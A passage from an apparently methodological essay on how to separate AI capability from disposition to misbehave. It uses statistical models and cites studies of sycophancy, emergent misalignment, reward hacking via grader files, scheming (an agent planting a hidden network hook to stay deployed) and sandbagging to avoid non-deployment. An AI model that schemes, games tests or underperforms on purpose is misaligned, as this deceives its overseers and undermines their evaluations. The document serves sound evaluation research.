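On harder questions the pattern reverses. Yang and colleagues gave eight systems logic puzzles and had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three turns. They counted a puzzle as solvable for a system if the system got it right in at least 80% of its other attempts, before any pressure, and as unsolvable if it did so in at most 20%. On the puzzles that took the most work to check, systems gave in 3.5% of the time if they could solve the puzzle and 35.5% if they couldn't.

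A constant floor can't repair the product model here. Whatever the value of g, P = g + (1 − g)cd never falls as c rises. A formula that does allow this is

P = kd + (1 − k)u,

where k is the probability that the system knows the answer, d is the probability that it gives in although it knows, and u is the probability that it gives in when it doesn't know. With the rates from the puzzles, a system that knows 90% of the answers gives in 6.7% of the time, and one that knows 20% gives in 29% of the time. The product model is the special case in which u is zero.

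Two of the systems also took the test with their reasoning set to the maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 then solved all of the hardest puzzles it completed, up from 70%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98%, up from 24%. Neither ever gave in. This is more likely because the systems no longer had to rely on the user than because reasoning made them less eager to please, though a tester with only the original scores might have concluded that it did.

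Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, make a similar distinction for factual questions in six languages. They call it "true sycophancy" when a system changes a correct answer under pressure and "uninformed deference" when it changes an incorrect one. Depending on the set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B showed true sycophancy in 23% to 32% of trials and uninformed deference in 41% to 42%. The corresponding rates were 23% to 28% and 24% to 27% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 17% to 19% and 14% to 15% for GPT-5.4 mini. Their figures imply that the systems changed 21% to 64% of their correct answers and 64% to 85% of their incorrect ones.

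The second range should not count entirely against the systems, because the simulated users objected without naming an alternative, and reconsidering a wrong answer when someone objects is often sensible.

The product model works well and is informative when applied only to true sycophancy. On one set of questions, Qwen answered 70% correctly in English and 60% in Japanese. It then abandoned 64% of its correct English answers and 10% of its correct Japanese ones. The product is 0.45 for English and 0.06 for Japanese, and nearly all the difference comes from d.

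Testers can get the same benefit by restricting their items in advance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) includes a question only if the correct answer is the system's most probable response and appears reliably across repeated answers. This makes d easier to interpret, but the result no longer covers questions at the edge of a system's knowledge, where users may be most likely to mislead it.

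### When incompetence produces the bad output

The product model fails for misbehavior that results from a lack of ability. Hallucination, in which an AI system states made-up facts, is the clearest example. A system that doesn't know who wrote a novel may name someone anyway. Disposition still matters, because another system might admit that it doesn't know. The formula should be closer to (1 − k) × d, where k is the probability that the system knows the answer and d is now the probability that it guesses when it doesn't. If d is 0.5, a system that knows half the answers hallucinates on 25% of questions, and one that knows 90% hallucinates on 5%.

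A large benchmark of emergent misalignment allows a rough check of how capability relates to several kinds of misbehavior. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow task makes an AI system misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight systems on each of thirteen datasets, such as incorrect legal advice or insecure code. They tested for eight kinds of misbehavior with 3,202 items, leaving out any from the subject area of the training data. They also trained control systems on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts.

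Each behavior's score was the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise. A system that went from misbehaving in 20% of answers to 60% would score 0.5.

The training might also have made the systems less competent, which would distort the results for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination. The judges compare those answers with a reference, so lost knowledge would look like worse behavior. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested science knowledge, math and instruction-following before and after training, and correlated the change in capability with the change in misbehavior. The correlations were −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination.

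The negative signs mean systems that lost more capability tended to show more misbehavior. If these behaviors had required capability and dispositions had stayed the same, losing capability would have reduced misbehavior and the signs would be positive. The correlation is strongest for hallucination, where incompetence leads most directly to the bad output. But all four correlations are weak, and incompetence was clearly not the main cause. On these four behaviors, misbehavior rose by an average of 0.261 after training on bad answers and fell by 0.023 in the controls, although the two groups' average changes in capability differed by only 1.5 percentage points. Ministral 3 14B may be an exception, since it had the largest overall rise in misbehavior and also lost 6.7 points of capability.

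The benchmark is not a good test of gating, however. Six of the eight systems changed by less than two points in capability on average, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The capability tests also don't measure the ability to misbehave. Half of the deception items give the system a fact and then pressure it to deny that fact, which takes very little skill. If c is near 1 before and after training, gating can't show up in the results. The training also changed dispositions, and a large change in d can hide a small change in c.

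Gating is more plausible for some of the other four behaviors, such as giving dangerous instructions, because detailed instructions require knowledge. But the correlations cover only behaviors that the judges score against a reference.

Judging errors also weaken such correlations. The two AI judges' agreement with a human annotator averaged 0.59 and 0.60 across the eight behaviors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For deception, it was only 0.44 and 0.36. The judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.80, but the human-labeled sample was chosen to include many difficult cases, which may have lowered their agreement with the annotator.

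### Capability that changes disposition

When capability gates disposition, a system that lacks the capability can't show the disposition, but gaining the capability does not change δ. Capability might also change δ itself. A system that understands a rule better may be more willing to follow it, or may be better at finding excuses to break it.

Yang and colleagues found one possible example. Some of their simulated users pushed the system to endorse a personal choice that had no correct answer. Any of the systems could have agreed, so c was about 1. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's choice in 25% of conversations, down from 44%, while GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed, from 91% to 90%. The results suggest that longer reasoning can change the inclination to agree and that the effect depends on the system, although more reasoning is not quite the same as more capability.

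The product model can include such an effect if δ depends on θ. For example, if b and t are zero and δ = −0.5θ, more capable systems are less inclined to misbehave. P is then 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.12 at θ = −2, 0, 1 and 4. Misbehavior first increases because the system becomes able to do it, then decreases because its disposition improves.

Capability and disposition can also be correlated across systems even if neither affects the other. For example, the developer with the most capable systems might also spend the most on safety training. Voudouris and colleagues regard capabilities and propensities as conceptually independent, which is compatible with any correlation between them. The product model is also compatible with any correlation, because its formula describes how the two traits combine within one system, not how they are distributed across systems.

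A correlation between capability and misbehavior isn't enough to establish gating. *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger systems generally cheat more. Gating could produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the stronger systems tested happened to be more inclined to cheat. In *EvilGenie*, exploitation decreased as capability increased among Anthropic's reasoning systems, which gating alone can't explain. The more capable systems may have had better dispositions, or less reason to cheat because they could solve the problems honestly.

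The product model also assumes that d rises steadily with δ, but some tendencies do harm when a system has either too much or too little of them. Suppose δ is a system's readiness to change its answer when a user objects, and the item records whether its final answer is wrong. If δ is too high, the system will abandon correct answers. If it is too low, the system will keep wrong ones, as GPT-5.4 mini did in 6% to 8% of Pokharel and Agrawal's trials. The probability of a wrong final answer is then lowest at a moderate δ, which calls for something like the two-sided curve of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. Alternatively, testers can score the two failures separately, so that the probability of abandoning a correct answer rises steadily with δ and the probability of keeping a wrong one falls steadily.

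## Why can disposition not be estimated for an AI system that lacks the capability?

Because d is at most 1, the formula P = c × d means a system can't misbehave more often than it is able to. Spray and colleagues quote a 1985 paper by Ansley and Forsyth that describes the same limit for exam questions, where the probability of the whole response can't exceed the smallest component probability.

If c is 0.01, the misbehavior rate can range only from 0%, for a system that takes no opportunity to misbehave, to 1%, for a system that takes every one. Small errors from other sources can easily hide differences in disposition within that range. Even the accurate AI judges in Yang and colleagues' sycophancy study wrongly flagged about 3% of innocent replies.

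Beigi and colleagues ran their coding experiment on systems of several sizes. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, exploited the tests in 8% of cases, while three systems with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so in 45% to 50%. But the small system also scored only 0.10 on understanding how the tests worked and could be fooled, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the larger ones. These scores are not values of c, but if they were, the small system's d would be 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, about as high as the larger systems' d of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If its score were 0.2, its d would be 0.4, well below theirs. When c is this low, a small error in it can change whether the small system appears as disposed to misbehave as the larger ones.

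### How much one run tells

Fisher information measures how much one response tells about a parameter. For an item scored 0 or 1, it is the square of the rate at which P changes with the parameter, divided by the variance of the response, P(1 − P). Let d = σ(a(δ + t)), where a is the item's discrimination, and assume that the tester already knows c. Then P changes with δ at the rate a·c·d(1 − d), and the information about δ is

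I = a²c²d²(1 − d)² / (cd(1 − cd)) = a²cd(1 − d)² / (1 − cd).

As c goes to zero, so does the information. The standard error of an estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.5 requires a total of 4. With a = 1 and d = 0.5, that takes the following number of runs:

| c | Information per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 48 |
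| 0.05 | 0.0064 | 624 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | about 3,200 |

Even then the estimate is rough, since a 95% interval for d would run from about 0.27 to 0.73.

Halving c from 1 to 0.5 triples the number of runs needed. The number would double just because half of the runs now contain no usable opportunity to misbehave. It rises further because the tester doesn't know why a run was clean. If the tester could see in every run whether the system was able to misbehave, the information would be a²cd(1 − d), and 320 runs would be enough at c = 0.05 instead of 624.

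Rare misbehavior also makes δ hard to estimate. With d = 0.05, estimating δ to a standard error of 0.5 takes 84 runs at c = 1 and about 8,900 at c = 0.01. This is less of a problem for a capable system, because δ is on the logit scale, which stretches out differences between small probabilities. A d of 0.01 and a d of 0.001 are 2.3 logits apart, but a tester who can't tell them apart still knows that a capable system rarely takes its opportunities to misbehave. The tester doesn't know this about an incapable system.

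### What a clean record rules out

Medical statisticians often have to interpret a record with no bad events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The usual "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. Here that is 3/167, or 1.8%.

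Under the product model, the rule limits P, so dividing by c gives the limit on d:

d < 3/(cn).

The product cn is the expected number of runs in which the system was able to misbehave, and the limit on d depends on this number rather than on the total number of runs. After 100 clean runs, the limit on d is about 0.03 if c is 0.9, 0.06 if c is 0.5, and 0.3 if c is 0.1. If c is 0.01, the formula gives 3, which does not constrain d because a probability cannot exceed 1.

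The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record given d, shows the same thing. With c = 0.01, a system that takes all 100 opportunities has a 0.99^100 = 0.37 chance of a clean record, and a system that takes none is certain to have one. A clean record is therefore less than three times as likely from a system that never tries to misbehave as from one that tries every time. With c = 0.9, a system that takes every opportunity has a 0.1^100 chance of a clean record, which is practically zero.

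When c = 0.01, it takes about 300 clean runs before the rule excludes any value of d, and about 3,000 to lower the upper limit on d to 0.1.

### What the software reports

A program may still return a number for the disposition of an incapable system. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the δ that makes the observed record most probable. If the record is all zeros, a lower δ always fits better, so the estimate falls toward minus infinity. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, an online textbook chapter, shows the opposite case, in which a test-taker gets everything right and the likelihood keeps rising as ability goes to plus infinity. Depending on its settings, a program will report either an infinite value or the large negative number at which it stopped searching. This happens whether c is 0.9 or 0.01, so the restrained system and the unaware system get the same estimate.

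A single misbehavior can move the estimate of δ from minus infinity to plus infinity. If c is 0.01 and the system misbehaves once in 100 runs, its observed rate equals c, so the best-fitting d is 1 and the estimate of δ is plus infinity. No outcome of 100 runs gives a finite estimate. A system that takes half of its opportunities to misbehave has a 61% chance of an estimate of minus infinity and a 39% chance of plus infinity.

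The common remedy is to multiply the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before we see the data (Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons, 2026, *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis*). The resulting posterior distribution always gives a finite estimate if the prior is an ordinary bell curve, but for an incapable system this estimate reflects little more than the prior.

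For example, suppose the prior for δ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and t is 0. After 100 clean runs at c = 0.01, the posterior mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.99. At c = 0.9, the same record moves the mean to −3.4 and halves the standard deviation. A more trusting analyst might start with a mean of −3 and, at c = 0.01, would end at about −3.1. At that capability, the two priors give a d of roughly 0.45 and 0.04 from identical data.

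Programs that fit many AI systems at once often estimate the prior from the whole group. They then give an incapable system roughly the group's average disposition. If capability and disposition are correlated in the group, they adjust this average by extrapolating from the more capable systems. The result may be a sensible guess, but it uses hardly any evidence from the system's own behavior.

A flat prior, which treats all values of δ as equally plausible, doesn't help estimate δ. Flat priors may not produce a proper posterior distribution, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1 (*The Bayesian Way*, 2025). The posterior is improper here because the likelihood of a clean record stays close to 1 however far δ falls.

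Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to be neutral can also give different results. With no events in 10 trials, the upper 95% limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 0.238, depending on which standard "noninformative" prior the analyst chooses. They recommend using a prior that reflects real knowledge and reporting the whole posterior distribution. This is good advice for AI testing too, although analysts may have little real knowledge to put into the prior for an incapable system.

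At a minimum, testers can flag such estimates. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) analyzes a five-item test that 298 of 1,000 examinees answered perfectly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum likelihood estimate for these examinees was 1, while the posterior mode was 0.75 and the posterior mean was 0.67. The paper recommends flagging maximum likelihood estimates at the end of the scale instead of reporting them as trait levels. The same practice should work for an AI system with a clean record, but testers should report an estimate of c with the flag, because a clean record is much stronger evidence about disposition when c is high.

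### When capability is unknown too

So far, the tester has known c, so enough runs would eventually have given a precise estimate of δ, even though the data were weak. If c is unknown and the tester sees only how often the system misbehaves, more runs give a precise estimate only of the product of c and d. Any pair of values with that product fits the data equally well, so statisticians say that c and d are not identified.

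If a system misbehaves in 2% of a million runs, it may be able to misbehave in only 2% of runs and always do so, or it may be able to in every run and do so 2% of the time. The misbehavior rate is the product of c, the probability that the system is able to misbehave, and d, the probability that it does so when able, so neither can be below 0.02. Misbehavior therefore puts a lower bound on the disposition, but without information about c, no amount of good behavior can show that the disposition is weak.

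With a prior, the analyst will again get an estimate. If the analyst considers all values of c and d between 0 and 1 equally likely, and unlimited testing shows that P is 0.02, the posterior median for d is 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.91. If the analyst instead believes c is between 0 and 0.1, the median is 0.45. Further runs would change neither figure. *The Bayesian Way* explains that once the identified parameters are fixed, the data add nothing to what the prior implies about the others. Checking that the estimate has moved away from the prior is also not enough. In the first case the median for d moved from 0.5 to 0.14, but the size of that shift depended on the assumption about c.

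Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that a prior can sometimes identify a parameter that the data alone cannot. Anyone who used such a prior to estimate a disposition would have to justify it on grounds other than the test results.

Ecologists have a similar problem. A surveyor records a bird only if the bird is present and the surveyor notices it, so surveyors who visit each site once can estimate only the product of these two probabilities. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) shows that in some models of wildlife records, different combinations of abundance and observation produce exactly the same distribution of data, so collecting more data doesn't help distinguish them. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) shows that this happens in its model whenever the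 probability of observation is the same everywhere.

Sólymos and Lele (2015) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, they show that the two probabilities can be separated using the shape of their curves if the conditions vary enough. At least one probability has to follow a suitable curve, such as the logistic, and the two must not depend on exactly the same conditions. But they acknowledge that very large samples may be needed when the curvature is weak, and that yes-or-no data make estimation extremely difficult.

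The same approach could work for misbehavior in principle, since c and d both follow logistic curves. But a logistic curve is almost exponential far below its midpoint, so for a system that is both weak and disinclined to misbehave, P is close to exp(θ − b + δ + t), which depends on capability and disposition only through their sum.

A system with capability c = 0.01 and disposition d = 0.5 would misbehave in 0.5% of runs, and so would one with c = 0.05 and d = 0.1. If the tester raises the temptation by one logit, their rates become 0.73% and 1.16%, respectively. Telling the systems apart with reasonable confidence would take about 6,000 runs at each level of temptation. This estimate assumes that the curve is exactly logistic and that the tester knows how much the temptation has increased.

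Measuring capability separately doesn't reveal the disposition of an incapable system. This is clearest in an all-or-nothing model such as DINA. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (Gu and Xu, 2018) shows that whether such models can be identified depends on which attributes each item requires. If every item requires both capability and disposition, all systems that lack at least one of them have the same response probabilities. Adding items that require only capability separates the capable but disinclined systems from the incapable ones, but incapable systems still have the same response probabilities whether or not they are inclined to misbehave.

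### More runs or easier scenarios

Repeating the same difficult scenario is an inefficient way to estimate disposition. If c is unknown, more runs only make the estimate of P more precise. The tester first has to estimate c with a separate capability test, and if c is 0.01, estimating it to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 10,000 runs. Even once c is known, each halving of the standard error for disposition takes four times as many runs of the original scenario.

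An easier scenario raises c, so the tester needs fewer runs. Making the misbehavior 4.6 logits easier to notice and carry out raises c from 0.01 to 0.5, which cuts the runs needed in the earlier example from about 3,200 to 48. At c = 0.9, 20 runs are enough. Not knowing c exactly also matters less in an easier scenario. If the tester is confident only that c is between 0.9 and 1, then d is between P and 1.11P, which is precise enough for most purposes.

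Research on exams supports the same conclusion. Hsu and Wang (2019), in *Multidimensional computerized adaptive testing using non-compensatory item response theory models*, simulated tests in which a program chooses each item based on the answers so far. On average, the program chose items whose difficulty was below the examinees' ability. In a one-trait model like those in the first section, an item is usually most informative when its difficulty matches the person's ability. In a product model, a person fails each component half the time when the difficulties match their abilities, and each failure hides the results of the other components. Applying these simulations to AI systems is an inference, but the information formula supports it because information (I) always increases with c.

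The easier scenario must leave the temptation unchanged, or at least change it by a known amount. For example, if a tester points out the grader's file, the system may interpret this as permission to use the file or as a sign of a trap.

### Does an incapable system's disposition matter?

As long as c stays at 0.01 in the situations where people use the system, the system will misbehave in at most 1% of runs whatever its disposition, so we can bound the risk without estimating disposition. A clean record is then reassuring about the risk, even if it doesn't show why the risk is low.

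Suppose two systems are each capable of misbehaving in 1% of runs (c = 0.01). When capable, the first misbehaves 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The chance of a clean record in 100 runs is 40% for the first and 99% for the second, so both may well pass the test. But developers try to make their systems more capable. If an upgrade raises c to 0.9 without affecting disposition, the first system will misbehave in 81% of runs and the second in 0.9%.

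*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against people, discusses the reverse case, a system that can scheme but is not inclined to. It accepts that such a system creates a risk, but one of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant system what to do. A system that is safe only because it cannot scheme offers no such assurance once it becomes more capable.

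The most obvious way for capability to increase is through a successor trained by similar methods. The disposition of today's system then matters only to the extent that the successor shares it, which is uncertain. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding system, warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as systems grow. If so, even a precise estimate of δ for a small system could be a poor guide to a larger one. Nor can we assume that the larger system will behave better, since *PropensityBench* found that general capability was largely unrelated to propensity under pressure. It leaves to future research how propensity changes from one version of a system to the next.

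Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing system, can add a missing skill while leaving much of the system unchanged. But it can also change the disposition, as research on emergent misalignment shows, so the δ from before fine-tuning may no longer apply.

Tools can raise c without any training. A system that can't search a large folder by itself may be able to once someone connects it to a search program. Voudouris and colleagues stress that the system with the tool is a different subject of measurement, with different capabilities. They compare safety filters to a box around a wine glass, which protects the glass but doesn't make it less fragile. Incapacity can likewise keep a disposition from showing without weakening it.

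A tester could also wait and measure the disposition after each upgrade, when c is higher. This is often the best plan because it tests the system people will use, but it works only if someone repeats the test before each new version or tool goes into use. If a developer releases a system's weights publicly, anyone can fine-tune the system or add tools, and nobody has to test the result.

### Can a system be inclined toward something it cannot conceive of?

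A deeper objection is that an incapable system may have no disposition to measure. A thermostat has never committed fraud, but it would be odd to call it honest or to say that it has an inclination toward fraud that we can't observe.

On the account of Voudouris and colleagues, a system can have a disposition without an opportunity to show it, just as a glass that nobody strikes is still fragile. But to measure the glass's fragility, we have to vary the force while keeping the glass the same. This suggests asking whether a change in the situation would make the misbehavior possible for the same AI system. The unaware system from the first section could copy the grader's file if someone pointed it out, so we can ask how often it would. If a system could misbehave only after further training, the question is about a different system, and the answer may depend on the training.

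Definitions of capability raise the same difficulty. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system is capable of whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Capability is thus what a system would achieve if it were inclined to act, while disposition is what it would do if it were able. A system that has no concept of an act can't try it in any ordinary sense, so it is unclear what either definition implies about that system.

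One response is to measure a broader disposition. A system that has no concept of financial fraud might still be able to take credit for work it didn't do or hide a mistake. Voudouris and colleagues suggest a similar strategy for acts that are too dangerous to test. Testers would vary the conditions in harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolate, as engineers estimate a material's breaking load without breaking it. Voudouris and colleagues consider the main scientific challenge to be finding conditions that harmless and dangerous tasks share. Applying the strategy to an incapable system also assumes that one δ covers both the simple acts and the act it can't yet conceive of. Evidence for that assumption would have to come from more capable systems.

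The other response is to leave disposition undefined for systems that lack the capability. Gu and Xu describe exam models in which one skill is a prerequisite for another. If capability were a prerequisite for disposition, an all-or-nothing model would have three groups instead of four: unable, able but disinclined, and able and inclined. The model would no longer divide unable systems into inclined and disinclined, so the data would not need to separate them. This seems right for the thermostat, but it would be a mistake for the unaware system, because a single hint could reveal a disposition that the model had treated as nonexistent.

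## What data would separate capability from disposition?

Whitely measured the components of a verbal analogy by giving people a separate subtask for each one. Testers of AI systems can do something similar by running each scenario in three versions. For the task in the first section, where a folder contains a file with the grader's answers, the versions might be:

- Recognition: the tester shows the system the folder and asks whether anything in it would let someone pass without doing the work.
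- Instruction: the tester points out the file and tells the system to pass by using it.
- Free choice: the tester gives the system the ordinary task and records whether it uses the file.

The recognition item tests whether the system notices the opportunity to misbehave, and the instruction item tests whether it can act on that opportunity when told to. Both depend only on capability, while the free-choice result also depends on disposition. AI systems are easier to test this way than people, who remember the subtasks they have done. A tester can run each version in a fresh session, so the recognition question doesn't alert the system to the opportunity before it makes its free choice.

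### A worked example

Suppose two systems produce these invented counts:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the file | 150 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Uses the file when told to | 160 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Uses the file in free choice | 36 of 400 | 2 of 400 |

System A notices the file 75% of the time and succeeds in using it 80% of the time when told to, so c = 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. It uses the file in 9% of free-choice runs, so

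d = P/c = 0.09/0.60 = 0.15.

The standard error of log d is roughly the square root of the sum of (1 − p)/x over the versions, where p is the observed rate and x is the number of successes in each version. For System A this is √(0.25/150 + 0.20/160 + 0.91/36) ≈ 0.17, which gives a 95% interval for d from about 0.11 to 0.21. The free-choice runs contribute 90% of the sum, so extra free-choice runs would help most.

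For System B, c = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 and P = 0.005, so d is about 0.17. System A misbehaves 18 times as often, but the two estimates of d are nearly the same. System B's estimate is much less certain, because two exploits in 400 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%. Even if c were exactly 0.03, d could be between 0.02 and 0.6.

### What the division assumes

Multiplying the two capability rates assumes that noticing the file and being able to use it are independent. If the runs in which a system fails to notice the file are also the ones in which it would fail to use it, c is higher than the product. It can't be higher than the smaller of the two rates or lower than their sum minus 1. For System A, c is therefore between 0.55 and 0.75 and d is between 0.12 and 0.16, so the assumption makes little difference. For System B, c is at most 0.10 but could be as low as the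 misbehavior rate, so d could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.

Dividing P by c also assumes that the system is as capable in the free-choice runs as in the capability tests. But a test question about shortcuts prompts the system to look for them, and in an ordinary run the same system might never open the folder. The tests would then overstate c, and the division would understate d. Logs of the free-choice runs can help by showing how often the system at least opened the file.

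Pooling different scenarios can also distort the estimate of d. Suppose that c is 0.9 and d is 0.1 in half of the scenarios, and that c is 0.1 and d is 0.9 in the other half. The misbehavior rate is 0.09 in both halves and the average c is 0.5, so dividing the rate by the average c gives d = 0.18, although the average d is 0.5. The pooled estimate mostly reflects the scenarios in which the system is capable. Dividing within each scenario avoids this, as does fitting a product model in which every scenario has its own capability demand b and temptation t.

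### Scenarios with and without guidance

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares something close to the instructed and free-choice versions. It tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want from the system. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an AI agent a harmless task that it should be able to complete without scheming, such as auditing a bank's security. Some versions add a long-term goal, which in the bank scenario is to make sure that the bank keeps using the agent. Others add the goal and hint at a way to achieve it, such as installing a hidden hook in an old part of the cash-machine network.

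OpenAI's o1 schemed in 74.4% of runs when given a goal but no hint, and in 98.0% when given a detailed hint. If the rate with the hint is the capability probability c, then the disposition probability is d = 0.744/0.980 = 0.76. But the same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 0.757/0.687 = 1.10, which is impossible for a probability.

Claude schemed less often with hints than without them, so its hinted rate can't be a pure measure of capability. Ruan and colleagues suggest that stronger guidance did not override its alignment or other constraints on its behavior. Its unhinted rate is better evidence of capability because, judging errors aside, a system that schemes in 75.7% of runs must be able to scheme in at least that many.

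The hints may have the opposite problem for o1, because a detailed hint supplies a plan that o1 might not have produced on its own. With only a light hint, o1 schemed in 70.9% of runs. Ruan and colleagues conclude that o1 needs explicit strategic help to turn a goal into covert action reliably. If so, its c without hints was below 0.98 and its d was above 0.76.

The scenarios and the scoring also affect these rates. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four AI systems had schemed in it during a trial with a goal and a light hint. This ensures that scheming is possible in every scenario, but it makes the rates a poor guide to ordinary tasks. An AI judge decided which runs counted as scheming. Compared with human labels, the judge had accuracy and precision of 83.03% and missed no cases of scheming. These figures can all be correct only if it flagged every run in the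 comparison, so they give no evidence that it can recognize a run without scheming.

### What instructed tests cannot show

*SchemeArena* gave the systems their long-term goals, a practice that *Lessons from a Chimp* criticizes in earlier scheming research. If a system pursues a goal that a tester gave it, the result may show only that the system follows instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares such tests to attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Recordings later revealed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they took for spontaneous language.

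It suggests a simple control that keeps the conflict between instructions but changes the story. For example, a tester could tell a system to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If that system wavers between the desserts as often as another system wavers between finishing its task and shutting itself down, the second system's wavering is not special evidence of a wish to survive.

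In the product model, a clear instruction to misbehave raises the temptation t until d is close to 1, so P is close to c. The instructed version can therefore measure capability but not disposition. A goal without an explicit instruction is somewhere in between. Ruan and colleagues describe scenarios with explicit goals as tests of capability, but they use the runs with a goal and no hint to measure propensity.

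With no goal, pressure or hint, the systems schemed in 21.7% to 31.9% of runs. Dividing these rates by o1's hinted rate gives a d between 0.22 and 0.33, instead of 0.76. Both results can be right, because d depends on the scenario. On the logit scale, the goal added roughly two units of temptation, assuming it did not also change c. Runs without a goal are better evidence of what a system does on its own initiative. But people often give AI systems goals, so a system that schemes whenever it has one is still dangerous.

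### Refusal and deliberate underperformance

Capability-only items underestimate a system's capability when it refuses to do what they ask. Suppose a system could use the grader's file in 90% of runs but refuses 60% of instructions to do so. Its measured capability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it misbehaves in 9% of free-choice runs, its estimated disposition is d = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25, but the true value is 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.10. The more often a system refuses to misbehave when instructed, the more this method overestimates its disposition to misbehave without instruction.

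Refusals, at least, are usually visible, so a tester can count them separately and divide successes by attempts, which here gives 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. This works if the system is as capable in the runs it refuses as in those it attempts. It may also help to give the request a legitimate purpose, such as asking the system to check whether students could cheat on the test. Beigi and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their system finished programs and asking what the tests failed to check, so it could show that it understood cheating without having to cheat.

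Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with because it looks like inability. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes two experiments on it. In one, researchers told a system to give wrong answers whenever the right ones might reveal dangerous information, and it did. The paper points out that this could be ordinary obedience. In the other, researchers gave a system the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. This is better evidence because nobody had told the system to fail, although the researchers had given it both the goal and the reason. A team at the UK AI Security Institute has since tested ways to detect underperformance.

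Testers can draw some conclusions even if they can't detect sandbagging, because a system can fake failure much more easily than success. If a system succeeds in 60% of runs when instructed to misbehave, its capability c is at least about 0.6, unless the successes were accidental. If it misbehaves in 1% of free-choice runs, its disposition d is at most 0.01/0.6 ≈ 0.017. Sandbagging would only make this limit too high, so it wouldn't lead a tester to conclude wrongly that d is low, but it could lead a tester to conclude wrongly that the system is harmless because c is low.

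### Tests that avoid asking for misbehavior

Ren and colleagues measure a system's knowledge without asking it to do anything wrong. To find out whether it believes a statement it made under pressure, they ask it about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no questions, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent. The system has no obvious reason to refuse or underperform on these questions. The answers establish capability for each statement separately, so no averaging is necessary.

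The MASK benchmark has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, one category omits the belief questions because the system's instructions already contain the relevant facts, so the testers supply the knowledge instead of measuring it.

The published results still don't quite give d. Ren and colleagues report how often each system is honest, how often it lies, and how often it evades, refuses or has no belief. Suppose a system is honest in 30% of cases, lies in 40%, and falls into the last group in 30%. If every case in that group is an evasion, the system had a belief each time, and d is 0.40. If it had no belief in any of them, it could have lied in only 70% of cases, and d is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. Separate figures for evasion and lack of belief would settle the value of d. Comparing systems is harder because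 a more knowledgeable system has beliefs about more obscure facts, and it may be more or less likely to lie about those. Comparing two systems only on facts that both know would avoid this problem.

*PropensityBench* removes most of the need for skill by giving systems ready-made tools for the harmful actions. A system only has to choose which tool to use, so c should be close to 1 and P close to d. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues likewise used easy items so that ability would not limit the results. *PropensityBench* then adds pressure, such as a shortage of resources, a deadline or an urgent mission. Its finding that general capability was largely unrelated to propensity under pressure is consistent with this design, because when every system is able to misbehave, more capability can raise the rate of misbehavior only by changing disposition.

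However, choosing a harmful tool that someone has supplied differs from searching for a way to do harm, and supplying the tool may change the temptation. The result applies to harder scenarios only if the same δ governs both kinds of choice. *PropensityBench* can't test this by itself because all its scenarios make the harmful action easy.

### Rating the demands in advance

Testers could also predict c from a system's results on ordinary tasks, using the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Its 18 rubrics cover demands such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three examples per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five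 people had agreed on.

A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The estimate uses only that system's results, so testing other systems doesn't change it.

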